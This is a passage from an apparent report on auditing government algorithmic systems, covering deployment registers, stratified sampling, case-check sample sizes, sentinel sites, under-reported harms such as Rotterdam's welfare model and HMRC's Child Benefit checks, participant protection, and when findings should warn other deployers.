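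The inventories have probably improved. GAO, Congress's audit office, reviewed the lists of 23 civilian agencies in 2023, and FedScoop reports that GAO found most of them incomplete or inaccurate. A year later, DHS (2024) announced that every use covered by the rules at the time was now listed publicly, at least in part. By January 2026, ICE's public list had grown to 51 uses, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). Some of that growth reflects new tools, so the increase doesn't show how much of the old gap DHS closed.

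When two lists overlap, a monitor can estimate how many deployments are missing from both. Suppose a register lists 40 deployments, a search of contracts finds 30, and 20 appear on both. The contract search found half of the registered deployments. If it is equally good at finding unregistered ones, the 30 it found are half of all deployments, so there are about 60 in total (40 × 30 ÷ 20). The two lists together contain 50, so about ten are missing from both. This method, called capture–recapture, usually gives too low a total here, because an agency that keeps a tool off the register may also describe it vaguely in its contracts.

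### The British and European registers

The UK government launched its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a public register of algorithmic tools, in November 2021. According to *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, it became mandatory for central government in 2025. The register covers tools that significantly influence decisions or interact with the public. It isn't limited to machine learning, so it could include a data match like HMRC's.

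The register has grown slowly. *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (Data in Government, May 2025) reported that 36 records had been published over the previous few months. Its examples included the Met Office's weather-forecasting supercomputer and a tool that chooses which vehicle-testing garages to inspect. Those records are useful, but both systems pose little risk to benefit claimants.

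The Home Office is among the first departments that the UK government requires to publish records. Yet in October 2026 Open Rights Group reported that neither asylum tool was on the register, 15 months after one of them had reached every decision-making unit. The records may have been delayed, since a minister's answer that February, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026), described the register as a "phased mandatory rollout". A monitor who sampled only from the register could not have selected either tool.

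Open Rights Group got its information from 11 written questions and two letters that two MPs sent to ministers between March and August 2026, and from six responses to freedom of information requests. Electronic Immigration Network's *Report warns use of AI in immigration system* describes Chiusi's finding that the Home Office often relied on national security exemptions when answering such requests. Outsiders cannot tell whether Cerberus, a Home Office project that assesses risks at the border, uses machine learning or fixed rules. It should still go on the list, with its mechanism marked "unknown".

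The European Commission's *Article 49* will require providers to list high-risk systems in a European Union register before launch, and public authorities to register their use of them. Entries for policing, migration, asylum and border control will go into a section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can open. This exception does not cover benefit systems.

The locked entries also contain less information. Comparing the full list of fields in Statewatch's *Annex II* with Article 49 shows what the police and border agencies can omit. Their suppliers don't have to describe the data a system uses or how it works, and the agencies don't have to summarise their assessments of its effects on fundamental rights and data protection. Officials who open the locked section can therefore learn that a system exists and who uses it, but they will have to ask for most of what they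 need to judge its risk.

There is a reasonable case for some secrecy, because a smuggler could benefit from knowing exactly what triggers a search. The case is much weaker for a tool that summarises an applicant's own interview. The authorities with access could draw a random sample from the locked section and publish only the totals.

The register can't be sampled yet. Henning (2026), in *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards*, reported that the Commission did not expect to open it until the second half of 2027. The amendments that postponed the high-risk rules left the separate article on registration unchanged, so companies may already be required to register even though the database doesn't exist.

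### Strata and weights

Suppose a monitor has a list of 200 deployments, of which 40 are low-accountability, and can inspect only 36. If it picked 36 at random from the whole list, it would get about seven low-accountability deployments, too few to say much about them. Instead, it divides the list into strata, which are groups it samples at different rates, and inspects 20 of the 40 low-accountability deployments and 16 of the other 160. A deployment "fails" if checkers find a serious error in any of 59 of its cases, chosen at random.

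| Stratum | On the list | Inspected | Failing | Weight | Estimated failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-accountability | 40 | 20 | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| Other | 160 | 16 | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 200 | 36 | 8 | – | 32 |

The weight is 1 divided by the chance of selection. Each low-accountability deployment in the sample had a one-in-two chance, so it represents two deployments. Each other deployment in the sample had a one-in-ten chance, so it represents ten. The estimate is 6 × 2 + 2 × 10 = 32 failing deployments, or 16% of the list. Dividing the 8 failing deployments by the 36 inspected would give 22%, which is too high because the monitor deliberately inspected a larger share of the stratum where failures are more common.

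The 16% is still a rough figure. The standard formula for a stratified sample gives a 95% margin of error of about 26 deployments either way, so the real number could plausibly be anywhere from 8, the number already found, to 58. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the larger stratum, where one more failure in the sample would have raised the estimate by ten deployments.

Dividing the 36 inspections in proportion to the size of the strata would have given a margin of about 21, but the monitor would have inspected only seven low-accountability deployments. The uneven split makes sense if the monitor is mainly concerned about the people in those settings.

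In the sample, 30% of low-accountability deployments failed, compared with 12.5% of the others, but this doesn't establish that low-accountability deployments fail more often. If both strata were equally likely to fail, a gap at least this large in the same direction would occur by chance about one time in five.

These weights count deployments, not people, so a tool that affects 300 prisoners counts as much as one that screens a million benefit claims. To estimate how many decisions were wrong, the monitor needs a second weight for the cases it checks. Suppose it selects half of the deployments in a stratum and checks 59 of the 5,900 cases at one of them. Each case there had a 1/2 × 1/100 = 1/200 chance of being selected, so each error found represents about 200 errors.

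The selection method should prevent the monitor from choosing the deployments it prefers. The monitor can number the deployments, publish the numbered list (or deposit it with an auditor if some entries are confidential), and only then draw random numbers. Before the draw, it should score accountability and fix the strata. It should also remove duplicates from the list, because a deployment listed twice is roughly twice as likely to be selected.

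### How many cases to check at each site

If a system gets a share *p* of its cases wrong, the chance that *n* randomly chosen cases contain no error is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one error, the monitor must review enough cases to bring that chance down to 5%. The last column of the table assumes 72 minutes per case, roughly how long officials in the asylum pilot took to review a transcript without a summary.

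| Error rate | Cases to check | Hours of checking |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 35 |
| 5% | 59 | 71 |
| 1% | 299 | 359 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,594 |

Checking 59 cases takes one person about two weeks, and checking 299 takes about ten weeks. Across 36 sites, the totals are 2,124 and 10,764 cases. Most monitors could check 59 cases at every site, but 299 at only a few.

A practical approach is therefore to check 59 cases at every site, then check more wherever an error turns up. A single error in 59 cases doesn't show that a system is wrong 5% of the time. A system with a 1% error rate would produce at least one error in 59 cases about 45% of the time, so a second round is needed to distinguish systems with low error rates from those with high ones. The first round should also cover the same number of cases at every site, or the sites where checkers examined the most cases will appear to be the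 worst.

If checkers find no errors in *n* cases, the true error rate is probably below 3/*n*. This rule of three comes from the same formula, because (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3. The rate could still be about 5% after 59 cases with no errors, or 1% after 300. At a site that makes 70,000 decisions, a 1% rate would mean 700 errors.

Checkers also miss some errors. If they notice only 80% of them, they need to check 373 cases instead of 299 to have the same chance of catching a 1% error rate. Small sites need fewer cases. At a prison with 200 scores, two of them wrong, checking 155 is enough.

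All of this assumes that the cases are drawn at random from the whole period. Errors often cluster around one interpreter, language or software version, so 59 files from the same week may contain none of them or many. The monitor should draw the case numbers itself, because a deployer that chooses the files may send the tidy ones, even without intending to mislead anyone.

### Rotating samples and sentinel sites

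A monitor can draw a new random sample every year or keep returning to the same places. Sentinel sites are places it watches closely and continuously to catch changes early. Public health agencies have used them for decades. For example, thousands of American clinics report each week what share of their patients have flu-like symptoms. The clinics see only a fraction of all flu cases, but a sharp rise in the share of their patients with symptoms is a good sign that a flu season has started.

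Sentinel sites can also detect new problems. In April 2009 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention identified a new strain of flu in two children in southern California. One had visited a clinic in a surveillance project near the Mexican border, and the other was in a study of a diagnostic test. The strain later caused a pandemic. The discovery was early for the United States, but the strain had probably been spreading in Mexico for weeks by then.

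Sentinel sites are much less reliable for measuring how common something is. India based its estimates of HIV infection largely on tests at selected public clinics, including those for antenatal care and sexually transmitted infections. The patients at these clinics were not typical of the population. In 2007, after a national household survey had tested more than 100,000 people and the government had added many more sites, officials cut the estimate from about 5.7 million people to about 2.5 million.

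The same strengths and weaknesses would apply to AI systems. HMRC's harmful Child Benefit checks ran from August to October 2025. A yearly sample of spring cases would have missed them, while a sentinel team reading a few dozen files a week would probably have noticed within weeks that eligible families were losing payments. But a sentinel team at HMRC would have learned nothing about asylum summaries. Staff who know they are being watched may also take more care than colleagues elsewhere, and agencies that volunteer as sentinel sites may already be better run.

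Random sampling avoids that bias but is slow. In the example above, the monitor would inspect each low-accountability deployment every two years on average, and each of the others every ten. It could still find some short-lived failures by drawing cases from the whole year, if the deployer kept the records, but only after the harm was over.

Sentinel sites are better at showing change. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a stable bias largely cancels out when an analyst compares two periods using the same method. If a sentinel site always has about half the error rate of other places, a doubling there still suggests that something has got worse. The change may be limited to that site, so it is worth checking a few others before drawing a wider conclusion.

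A monitor with enough money should use both sentinel sites and a random sample. It might choose four of the 40 low-accountability deployments as sentinel sites, preferably those with many decisions or with software that other agencies also use. Since it picked them deliberately, they should form their own stratum with a weight of 1. If it then randomly samples 20 of the remaining 36, each of those has a weight of 1.8. Comparing the two groups every year would show how far the sentinel sites differ from the rest.

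### When a deployer refuses access

Public auditors often have a legal right to see an agency's records, but researchers and campaign groups usually depend on the agency's cooperation. For example, the Home Office gave Open Rights Group redacted data protection assessments but refused to release the instructions it gives the language model or the details of its quality testing.

When a deployer refuses to take part, the monitor should keep the refusal in the sample and show how much it could change the results. Substituting a willing deployer from the same stratum would keep the sample at its planned size but skew the sample toward cooperative agencies, which may have less to hide.

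Suppose five of the 20 low-accountability deployments refuse to cooperate, and four of the other 15 fail. If none of the five would have failed, the failure rate for the stratum is 4 in 20, or 20%. If all five would have, it is 9 in 20, or 45%. For the whole list of 200, the estimate ranges from 28 to 38 failing deployments, or 14% to 19%. Publishing only the 27% rate among the 15 that cooperated would mean assuming that the five that refused fail at the same rate.

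An agency may refuse a request by not replying, citing a legal exemption, offering its own statistics without the underlying files, or saying that it never used the system. The monitor should record the type of refusal and the date. In the United States, the monitor can point out that OMB does not let agencies withhold an inventory entry to avoid embarrassment, though that rule does not cover access to individual cases.

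Partial evidence can narrow the range. Letters to claimants may show whether the agency stops payments before it checks, and tribunal decisions may describe individual errors. But these sources can show that a deployment failed more easily than that it didn't, so a monitor that finds no failures in them should leave the result as "unknown".

Legal appeals can open some files, but they take time. The lawsuit that produced the ICE records began in October 2024, according to Just Futures Law's *Pangea Legal Services et al v USCIS et al (DHS AI FOIA)*, and the internal count it revealed was already several months old by then. If a monitor can challenge only two of five refusals, it should choose the two at random, so that each successful challenge can represent two and a half refusals in the final estimate. Challenging the most suspicious agencies might uncover more wrongdoing, but it would not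 allow this weighting.

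## Finding harm when few people complain

Once the monitor has access to a deployer's files, it has to work out whether the sampled cases harmed anyone. Most agencies already count complaints and appeals, so those numbers are the easiest evidence to get. But they are weak evidence, because both depend on people noticing a mistake and deciding it is worth pursuing.

### Why few complaints can accompany a lot of harm

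*Research examining customers' experiences of DWP's complaints process* (Outhwaite and Coulter, 2026) reports that DWP, the UK benefits department, received about 23,700 complaints in the year to March 2025. DWP has more than 20 million customers, and its satisfaction score that year was 87%. If one customer in ten was unhappy, only about one in 84 unhappy customers complained formally.

The researchers interviewed 20 people who had complained formally and 20 who had used complaining language on the phone but had no formal complaint on record. Many of those without a recorded complaint believed they had made one. DWP tries to fix a problem before it records a formal complaint, so the number of complaints it records depends partly on its own procedure.

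People who are unhappy with a service often have reasons not to complain. For *Complaints Research*, Gosschalk, Prescott-Smith and colleagues (2023) surveyed 7,540 UK adults on behalf of the ombudsman that covers the National Health Service in England and government departments. Among people who had been unhappy with a service but had not complained, 45% thought complaining would change nothing and 28% feared it would lead to worse service later. That fear was twice as common among people with household incomes under £20,000 (38%) as among those with £60,000 or more (19%).

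Vulnerable people don't always complain less, though. In the same survey, 42% of unhappy people with a disability or long-term health condition had complained, compared with 29% of those without one. People from ethnic minorities were slightly more likely to have complained than white people (40% against 34%), although they were less likely to feel they had a right to. A monitor can't correct a complaint count by assuming that disadvantage always lowers it. An online survey is also a poor guide to how often prisoners or people who speak no English complain.

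Medicine has some of the best measurements of under-reporting, because researchers can count side effects in intensive studies of patients and then check how many reached the official reporting system. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) combined 37 studies from 12 countries and found that a median of 94% of side effects went unreported. The figure was still 85% in studies of particular drugs and their serious reactions. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, in which sheets of skin detach from the body, and only 4% of those cases reached the national reporting programme. Doctors can usually recognise such a reaction and safely report it, but an asylum applicant may not know about the software and may have a great deal to fear from complaining.

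Multiplying every complaint count by the same number would still be wrong. In the middle half of the drug studies, 82% to 98% of side effects went unreported, so the true total was about 6 to 50 times the number of reports.

Cases go missing when people never seek help, or when whoever helps them doesn't pass the case on. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a paper on police crash reports, cites a Scottish study in which police had no record of 45% of hospital admissions for road injuries. Hospital files can recover those cases, but they don't include injured people who stayed at home. Similarly, a legal-aid group's files can reveal claimants who never complained to the agency, but not those who asked nobody for help.

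### Six sources of evidence

| Evidence, strongest first | What it needs | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Independent re-decision of random closed cases | Full files and experienced decision-makers | Files may lack the person's side, and reviewers make mistakes too |
| Comparison with people the system did not flag | A random unflagged group, checked in the same way | Investigators may look harder at flagged people |
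| Overturn rates on appeal | Numbers of decisions, appeals and successes | People who appeal are not typical |
| Operational traces, such as calls and restored payments | Weekly records and the number of open cases | People who give up leave no trace |
| Staff reports | A confidential route and time to use it | Busy staff report little |
| Interviews through legal-aid groups and prison visitors | Trusted contacts and safeguards | People with no helper are missing |

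The order reflects how well each source can measure the rate of harm. Interviews come last, but they may reveal a problem before the other sources do.

### Deciding closed cases again

The monitor draws closed cases at random, removes the system's output and the original decision from each file, and gives the file to experienced decision-makers from outside the team that handled the case. Two of them separately decide the case on the law and evidence as they stood at the time, and a third settles any disagreement. If new evidence has turned up since, such as a payslip that the claimant found a year later, the reviewers make a separate judgement that takes it into account, because a decision that was reasonable on the original file can still be wrong about the claimant.

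Michigan did something similar when the agency reviewed its own fraud findings. An outside team would be more credible, particularly if it found that most of the decisions were right.

Officials also make mistakes without software, so a wrong decision may not be the tool's fault. To estimate the tool's effect, the monitor needs similar cases decided without it. Suppose reviewers reject 30 of 200 decisions made with the tool (15%) and 20 of 200 made without it (10%). The best estimate is that the tool raised the rejection rate by five percentage points, but the 95% margin of error is about 6.5 points either way, so the tool may not have raised it at all.

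An experiment can test more directly whether a tool like the Home Office's interview summariser leads reviewers to refuse more applicants. The monitor randomly assigns reviewers to two groups and gives both groups the same cases, but shows the summaries to only one. If that group refuses noticeably more applicants, the summaries are the likely reason.

Deciding a case again from its file works badly when the file is one-sided. If a claimant never received the agency's letter, the file shows only that they did not reply, and a careful reviewer may uphold the decision. Unless reviewers contact some of the claimants who did not reply to find out what happened, they will probably find too few mistakes in systems that treat a missing reply as proof of guilt.

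### Checking people the system did not flag

Investigators who find rule-breaking in a third of flagged cases can't know whether the system works well until they have checked some people at random.

From 2017 to 2021, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a machine learning model to choose welfare recipients for investigation, and it also investigated a random sample. Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, obtained the city's internal documents. About 21% of the randomly chosen recipients had broken some rule, deliberately or not, and the city's own evaluation rated the model only 50% better than random selection. If that means the model found violations 1.5 times as often, about 32% of the people it selected had broken a rule and 68% had not.

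The comparison is fair only if investigators don't know who was flagged and check everyone equally thoroughly. Random checks can also be unpleasant for people who have done nothing to attract them. Rotterdam's investigations could include home visits in which officials reportedly counted toothbrushes to see who lived there. Where an agency already makes random checks, as DWP does to estimate its overpayments, the monitor should use those.

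Comparing people just above and just below a system's threshold can also show the effects of being flagged. If a system flags everyone who scores 0.70 or more, people who score 0.69 and 0.71 should be very similar. If rent arrears are much more common just above the threshold, the investigations have probably caused some of them. This comparison requires data on arrears for both groups, and it fails if staff can adjust scores to move people across the threshold.

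### Inside Rotterdam's welfare model

Lighthouse Reports spent nearly two years trying to get access to a system of this kind. It sent freedom of information requests to governments across Europe, and Rotterdam was the only one of the dozens of cities it contacted that shared its model. The city first released the source code, a list of the inputs and its own evaluations. After months of negotiation, it also released the trained model, which the journalists could run on their own computers.

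The model combined 500 decision trees, each of which sorted people using up to nine yes-or-no questions. It used 315 inputs, including age, language skills, relationships and caseworkers' comments on appearance, to give each person a score between 0 and 1. The city ranked recipients by score and investigated about 1,000 of the highest-scoring each year.

The journalists ran two tests on each input. In the simpler one, they scored the real people in the training data and compared groups, for example the share of parents and of non-parents among the top 10% of scores. In the other, they made two copies of the data that were identical except for one characteristic, for example with everyone listed as a man in one copy and as a woman in the other. Any difference in the scores must come from that characteristic.

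The two tests could give very different results. Parents were over-represented among high scorers by a factor of almost 1.7, but changing the inputs so that everyone had one child raised the share of high scorers by only 9%. Most of the gap came from other things common among parents, such as a past relationship. When only gender was changed, women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be flagged. Changing the inputs on Dutch language skills from strong to poor more than doubled the chance of a flag.

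Combining characteristics had a larger effect. A migrant mother's profile was more than five times as likely as a single Dutch man's to be flagged. Some of these combinations were artificial, because changing one fact can produce an unrealistic profile, such as a 65-year-old with a baby. The journalists repeated the tests on synthetic data and got mostly similar results.

The model was also trained on very little data about young people, whom it scored as riskier. A representative training set would have included about 880 people under 27, but the real one had 52.

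These are strong findings about how the model treated different groups, but they don't show how many people it harmed. The city withheld the results of past investigations, citing privacy, so the journalists could not compare false positives among women and men. Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm* says that hundreds of people investigated because of the model lost their benefits. Some of those decisions were presumably correct. To estimate how many were wrong, someone would have to reassess a random sample.

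Complaints would not have revealed the pattern either. Outside auditors found that people could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them, according to Lighthouse Reports and WIRED. The city could have found the pattern much earlier by running a test for over-represented groups that was already in its code, but it told the journalists that it had never done so. It suspended the model in 2021 after other internal checks found bias that it could not remove.

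### When few people appeal

An overturn rate is the share of appeals that succeed. It depends heavily on who appeals, though people often treat it as an error rate.

Suppose an agency refuses 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and a tribunal decides every appeal correctly. If 10% of the wrongly refused people appeal and 1% of the others do, the tribunal hears 19 appeals and allows 10, an overturn rate of 53%. If fear or cost then cuts the appeal rate among the wrongly refused to 2%, the tribunal hears 11 appeals and allows 2, an overturn rate of 18%. The agency could present the lower overturn rate as an improvement, although it is still refusing 100 people wrongly.

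Data from American health insurance show how little an overturn rate can establish. Insurers often require patients to get approval before treatment. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* covers private plans, mostly for older people, and includes decisions made with and without AI. The insurers refused 4.1 million requests. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and 80.7% of those appeals succeeded at least in part.

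About 9% of all refusals were therefore successfully appealed (0.115 × 0.807). If every unappealed refusal was correct, at most 9% of all refusals were wrong. If every unappealed refusal was wrong, the figure would be about 98%. The true figure is somewhere in that range, and the 80.7% success rate for appeals barely narrows it.

A successful appeal may not mean the first decision was a mistake. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) points out that the original request may have lacked the right paperwork. Insurers in several programmes must now publish their overturn rates but not the number of appeals, so a rate of 0% can mean either that every appeal failed or that nobody appealed.

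The monitor should ask how many decisions were made, how many were appealed and how many appeals succeeded, and then have reviewers check a random sample of the refusals that nobody appealed. If 12% of the sample were wrong, the monitor can apply that rate to all unappealed refusals and add the result to the number of successful appeals. This gives a much better estimate of the total number of wrong refusals than either figure alone.

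### Operational traces, staff and interviews

Agencies also record signs of trouble in their routine work. HMRC, for instance, would have seen a problem in its calls per open enquiry that was not visible in its complaint total. Other useful signs are restored payments, decisions that staff reversed without an appeal, and emergency loans to people whose benefits had stopped. DWP found callers who had used complaining language, so it could presumably count them each week and compare that count with the number of open cases.

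Counts of answered calls and restored payments can misstate the harm. Fewer calls are answered when a phone line is jammed, so abandoned calls matter too. Counts of restored payments leave out people who gave up, and may include ineligible people if the agency restored everyone's payments to clear a backlog.

Some traces show mistakes that staff caught in time. Sidhu and colleagues note that older high-risk industries routinely track near misses, while no widely used system does so for AI. An official's corrections to AI-generated interview summaries, for example, are useful evidence about the tool even if nobody was harmed.

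Relying on staff to volunteer reports is less productive, as the Home Office's nearly empty inbox for bad summaries showed. Asking them "How many summaries did you correct this week?" in a short confidential survey would probably get more useful answers. Staff are especially good at explaining causes because they know which checks their managers dropped and which warnings nobody answered.

Interviews with affected people can reveal harm that isn't in any file, such as a debt to a relative or a missed course of medicine. Investigators can also use them to decide what to test. Lighthouse Reports interviewed more than a dozen people whom Rotterdam had investigated, and used their circumstances to build profiles to run through the model. But people who have found a lawyer or a prison visitor already have more help than most, so the share of interviewees who suffered harm isn't a reliable estimate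 of the rate among everyone affected.

Mengesha and colleagues recommend using surveys and data from the companies that run the systems to find harms too private or diffuse to appear in incident reports. A survey can count claimants who lost a payment, but not asylum applicants whose summaries were faulty.

### What repeat reports can reveal

A district with few reported problems may have few problems, or its residents may seldom report them. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) separates the two possibilities using cases where several people report the same problem. The paper is about city services and does not study harm from AI.

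The first report of a fallen tree shows that the tree is there. Further reports made before an inspector arrives help show how readily people in that area report such problems. The reporting rate is the number of these further reports divided by the total time between first reports and inspections.

Suppose ten fallen trees in one district each wait five days for an inspector after the first report, and residents make 20 more reports about them in that time. That is 20 reports over 50 tree-days, or 0.4 per tree per day, so a new fallen tree will wait 2.5 days on average for its first report. In another district, residents make only five more reports about the same number of trees over the same period, so the rate is 0.1 per tree per day and the average wait is ten days.

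The reporting rate can also be used to estimate the share of problems the city never hears about. If reports arrive independently at a steady rate *r*, the chance that nobody reports a problem lasting *t* days is *e*<sup>−*rt*</sup>. For a tree that lies in the road for five days, that chance is 14% in the first district and 61% in the second.

Liu and colleagues applied the method to reports about street trees in New York and about roads and water in Chicago. Some neighbourhoods reported similar problems three times as fast as others. A typical hazardous tree was first reported after an estimated 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. In New York, areas with higher incomes and more white residents tended to report faster.

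The method suits public problems that strangers notice separately. Liu and colleagues warn that it does not easily handle private ones, such as food poisoning, where the people affected are likely to talk to each other. A wrongly stopped benefit is usually private too. But some software faults affect many people at once, such as an update that rejects every payslip in a certain format. An agency could roughly estimate the reporting rate by treating such a fault as the event and each claimant's call as a report of it. It would have to keep repeat reports, with their dates and a code for each caller, instead of merging them into one ticket.

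### Estimating the cases nobody saw

More than one organisation may still learn of harms that are kept private. By comparing their records, capture–recapture can estimate how many harmed people none of them know about, just as it can estimate how many deployments are missing from two registers.

Suppose a legal-aid group has records of 60 people whose benefits an agency wrongly stopped, and an ombudsman has records of 50. Ten people are on both lists, so the two organisations have seen 100 people in all (60 + 50 − 10). The legal-aid group saw 10 of the ombudsman's 50, or 20%. If it also saw 20% of everyone harmed, the total is about 300 people (60 × 50 ÷ 10).

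Because so few people appear on both lists, statisticians usually apply a small correction, which gives (61 × 51 ÷ 11) − 1, or about 282. The 95% margin of error is roughly 128 either way, so the real total could plausibly be from about 150 to 410, but it is probably well above 100.

The estimate is too low when people on one list are more likely to be on the other. Suppose 300 people were harmed, and the legal-aid group helps 15 more of its clients write to the ombudsman. The ombudsman now has 65 cases, 25 of which are also on the legal-aid group's list. The simple formula gives 60 × 65 ÷ 25 = 156, about half the true number, although the two organisations have still seen the same 100 people between them.

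People whom neither organisation can reach cause a similar error. If another 200 claimants had no phone and no English, and never contacted anyone, the lists would be the same as they were at first, so the estimate would still be 300 when the true number was 500.

Other mistakes make the estimate too high. If the ombudsman turns away anyone with a lawyer, the overlap will be small. Failing to recognise the same person under two spellings of their name also reduces the overlap. Missing two of the ten matches would raise the simple estimate from 300 to 375.

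With three or more lists, analysts can allow for some of the links between them. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (Zens and Sigman, 2026) does this for deaths at sea, which did not involve AI. It sorts the sources behind an international database into four groups: UN and similar bodies, governments, charities, and the media. Its model allows for links such as newspapers repeating a coastguard's press release. The database recorded 25,712 people dead or missing from 2014 to 2025, and the paper estimates the true number at between about 32,000 and 41,000.

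Smaller incidents were more likely to go unrecorded. The database held an estimated 62% to 81% of the deaths but only 53% to 72% of the deadly incidents. If AI failures follow the same pattern, the records will leave out many small failures and make the typical one look more severe than it is. Zens and Sigman acknowledge that all four lists come from one database, whose staff may not have noted every source for an incident.

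### Protecting the people who take part

Each of these methods uses information that could hurt someone. A claimant may fear that the agency will punish them for talking, and an applicant without secure immigration status could lose far more than a payment. The monitor should recruit people through organisations they already trust, and the agency should not learn who took part.

Reviewing closed files can put the people in them at risk, because reviewers looking for wrongful refusals may also find someone who was overpaid or should not have been granted asylum. Before opening any files, the monitor and the agency should agree in writing that the review can lead to corrections in a person's favour but not to new action against them. If the law does not allow the agency to promise that, reviewers should work from files without names, and an independent body should keep the key that links files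 to names.

A court order can override a promise of confidentiality. In 2013 Boston College had to give police parts of its interviews with former members of Northern Irish paramilitary groups, although the interviewees had been told that the recordings would stay secret until they died. Immigration authorities could likewise seek a researcher's list of asylum applicants. Researchers are safest if they collect as little information as possible, ask about immigration status only if the study depends on it, and set a date for deleting names before anyone asks for them, because destroying records after a legal demand can be a crime.

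Matching people across two lists requires identifying details, but the organisations don't have to exchange names. Each can turn names and birth dates into codes using the same secret key, and a third party without the key can count the codes that match. The organisations should then destroy the key.

Removing names may not be enough to keep people anonymous. Rotterdam refused to give Lighthouse Reports its training data and sent charts instead, but the file behind the charts accidentally contained real people's records. The records had no names or postcodes, but a few dozen facts about someone's household, health and languages could let a neighbour recognise that person. The journalists moved the data to a secure location, restricted access, took legal advice, and decided to delete it after publication.

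Consent is especially difficult in custody. Prisoners may think that taking part will help them get parole, or that refusing will count against them. US rules for federally funded research require assurance that parole boards will ignore whether a prisoner took part, and researchers must tell prisoners this in advance. Officers should not choose the participants or sit in on interviews, and payment should be small enough that prisoners can comfortably decline to take part. Recorded phone calls are unsuitable for discussing staff or the software staff use.

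Researchers can instead interview people outside prison. According to UW News' *Why the technology used by incarcerated people is 'inefficient, unusable, frustrating'* (2026), Yael Eiger and her colleagues studied prison messaging by interviewing former prisoners and the relatives of current ones. Eiger said a message sent to ten people might reach only one or two, although the sender had paid for all ten. Former prisoners can speak more freely, but they may describe software that the prison has since replaced. If a study of a parole score recruited only former prisoners, it would also miss the people still in prison because of the score.

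## Deciding when a finding should warn others

A monitor that finds a failure at one agency has to decide whom else to warn. A needless warning costs other deployers money and makes them less likely to act on the next one, but without a warning, the same fault may hurt people elsewhere. The decision depends first on why the failure happened.

### Sorting the cause

| Cause | Example | Where it can recur |
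|---|---|---|
| A fault in the model or data | Travel records that miss a return journey | Wherever someone uses the same model or data |
| A fault in the process around it | Managers drop a check, or staff defer to a score | Wherever managers face similar pressures |
| Nobody could object | An obvious mistake stands for years because the people it hurts never see it | Only where accountability is also weak |

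Many failures have more than one cause, which the monitor can separate by imagining one change at a time. If every asylum applicant had a lawyer, a language model could still invent a policy note, but someone would be more likely to catch it. The monitor should therefore warn a law firm using the same model about the invented sources, though the firm has less reason to expect them to go unnoticed for years.

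To tell the possible causes of a failure apart, investigators need records of what changed and who approved it. Sidhu and colleagues recommend keeping both technical logs and organisational records that cover, for example, changes made after launch and the safeguards in place at the time. Without the organisational records, an investigator may blame the software for a failure that a staffing decision caused.

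### Comparing the other setting

Next, the monitor compares the model, task, data, staffing and incentives in the two settings. The decision to warn depends on whether the settings share the feature that caused the failure, not on how alike they are overall. A hospital and an asylum office have little in common, but a model that leaves facts out of long transcripts could do so in both. Two benefit offices might match on four of the five points and still differ on the one that caused the failure.

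HMRC's Child Benefit checks, which used data matching and no machine learning, are a good case to work through. Their faults fall under all three causes:

- Data: the travel records included cancelled trips and missed some return journeys.
- Process: HMRC stopped payments before asking questions and postponed the payroll check.
- Nobody could object: HMRC ended payments to people who did not reply, some of whom may have been eligible but unable to answer. This was a small part of the failure, since thousands of parents did call.

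The National Audit Office reports that DWP is considering using the same travel data for the benefits it runs. Banks will soon look for absences too. According to Which?'s *Can the DWP check your bank account*, new powers require them to screen accounts that receive certain benefits. For example, they will check whether someone on Pension Credit, a benefit for older people on low incomes, appears to have been abroad for more than four weeks.

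| | HMRC in 2025 | DWP, if it uses travel data | Bank checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Data matching | Probably data matching | Screening against set indicators |
| Task | Find parents who have moved abroad | Find claimants who have moved abroad | Find Pension Credit claimants who are abroad |
| Data | Home Office travel records | The same records | The bank's own records |
| Staffing | Temporary staff | Unknown | Unknown |
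| Incentives | A savings forecast | A savings target | A legal duty to screen |

DWP would receive the same faulty data. The ferry and rail journeys added since then should help, but the records still include trips that people booked and never took. The banks probably would not repeat the Northern Irish mistake, because someone who flew home to Dublin and drove north would soon use a bank card at home. But they could make other mistakes, for instance if a relative used a pensioner's card abroad.

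The process faults could recur in both places, and ill pensioners may find it harder than parents to answer a letter in time. The monitor should therefore warn DWP about the data and the order of the steps. For the bank checks, it should warn DWP against stopping anyone's payments based on a match.

### An earlier warning from the border

The Home Office ran into gaps in travel records before HMRC did. The Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration's *An inspection of exit checks* (2018) examined how the department matched people's journeys into and out of the UK. The department had no evidence of departure for 601,222 of the 10 million people whose permission to stay had expired in the previous two years, according to PoliticsHome's *Government accused of overpromising on migration*. Some had presumably overstayed, while others had left without a matching record. These gaps could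 make someone who had left seem to still be in the country, whereas the gaps in HMRC's Child Benefit checks made residents seem to have left.

In *HMRC 'function creep' means spying on your travel plans to block benefits* (2025), Privacy International objects to the reuse of border surveillance data for benefits. The case is a plausible but unproven example of transfer. It is unclear whether HMRC's matches came from the system that the inspector examined, and the 2018 figures do not show how many travellers officials wrongly treated as overstayers. Child Benefit would also score only about 6 or 7 out of 12 for accountability, which is too low to count as a well-overseen setting.

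If this was transfer, the usable lead time was about six years. HMRC also had a direct warning from the Home Office about the data's limits, which it heeded in the pilot but not in the rollout. So even an early, accurate warning may need repeating whenever the process changes.

### False alarms

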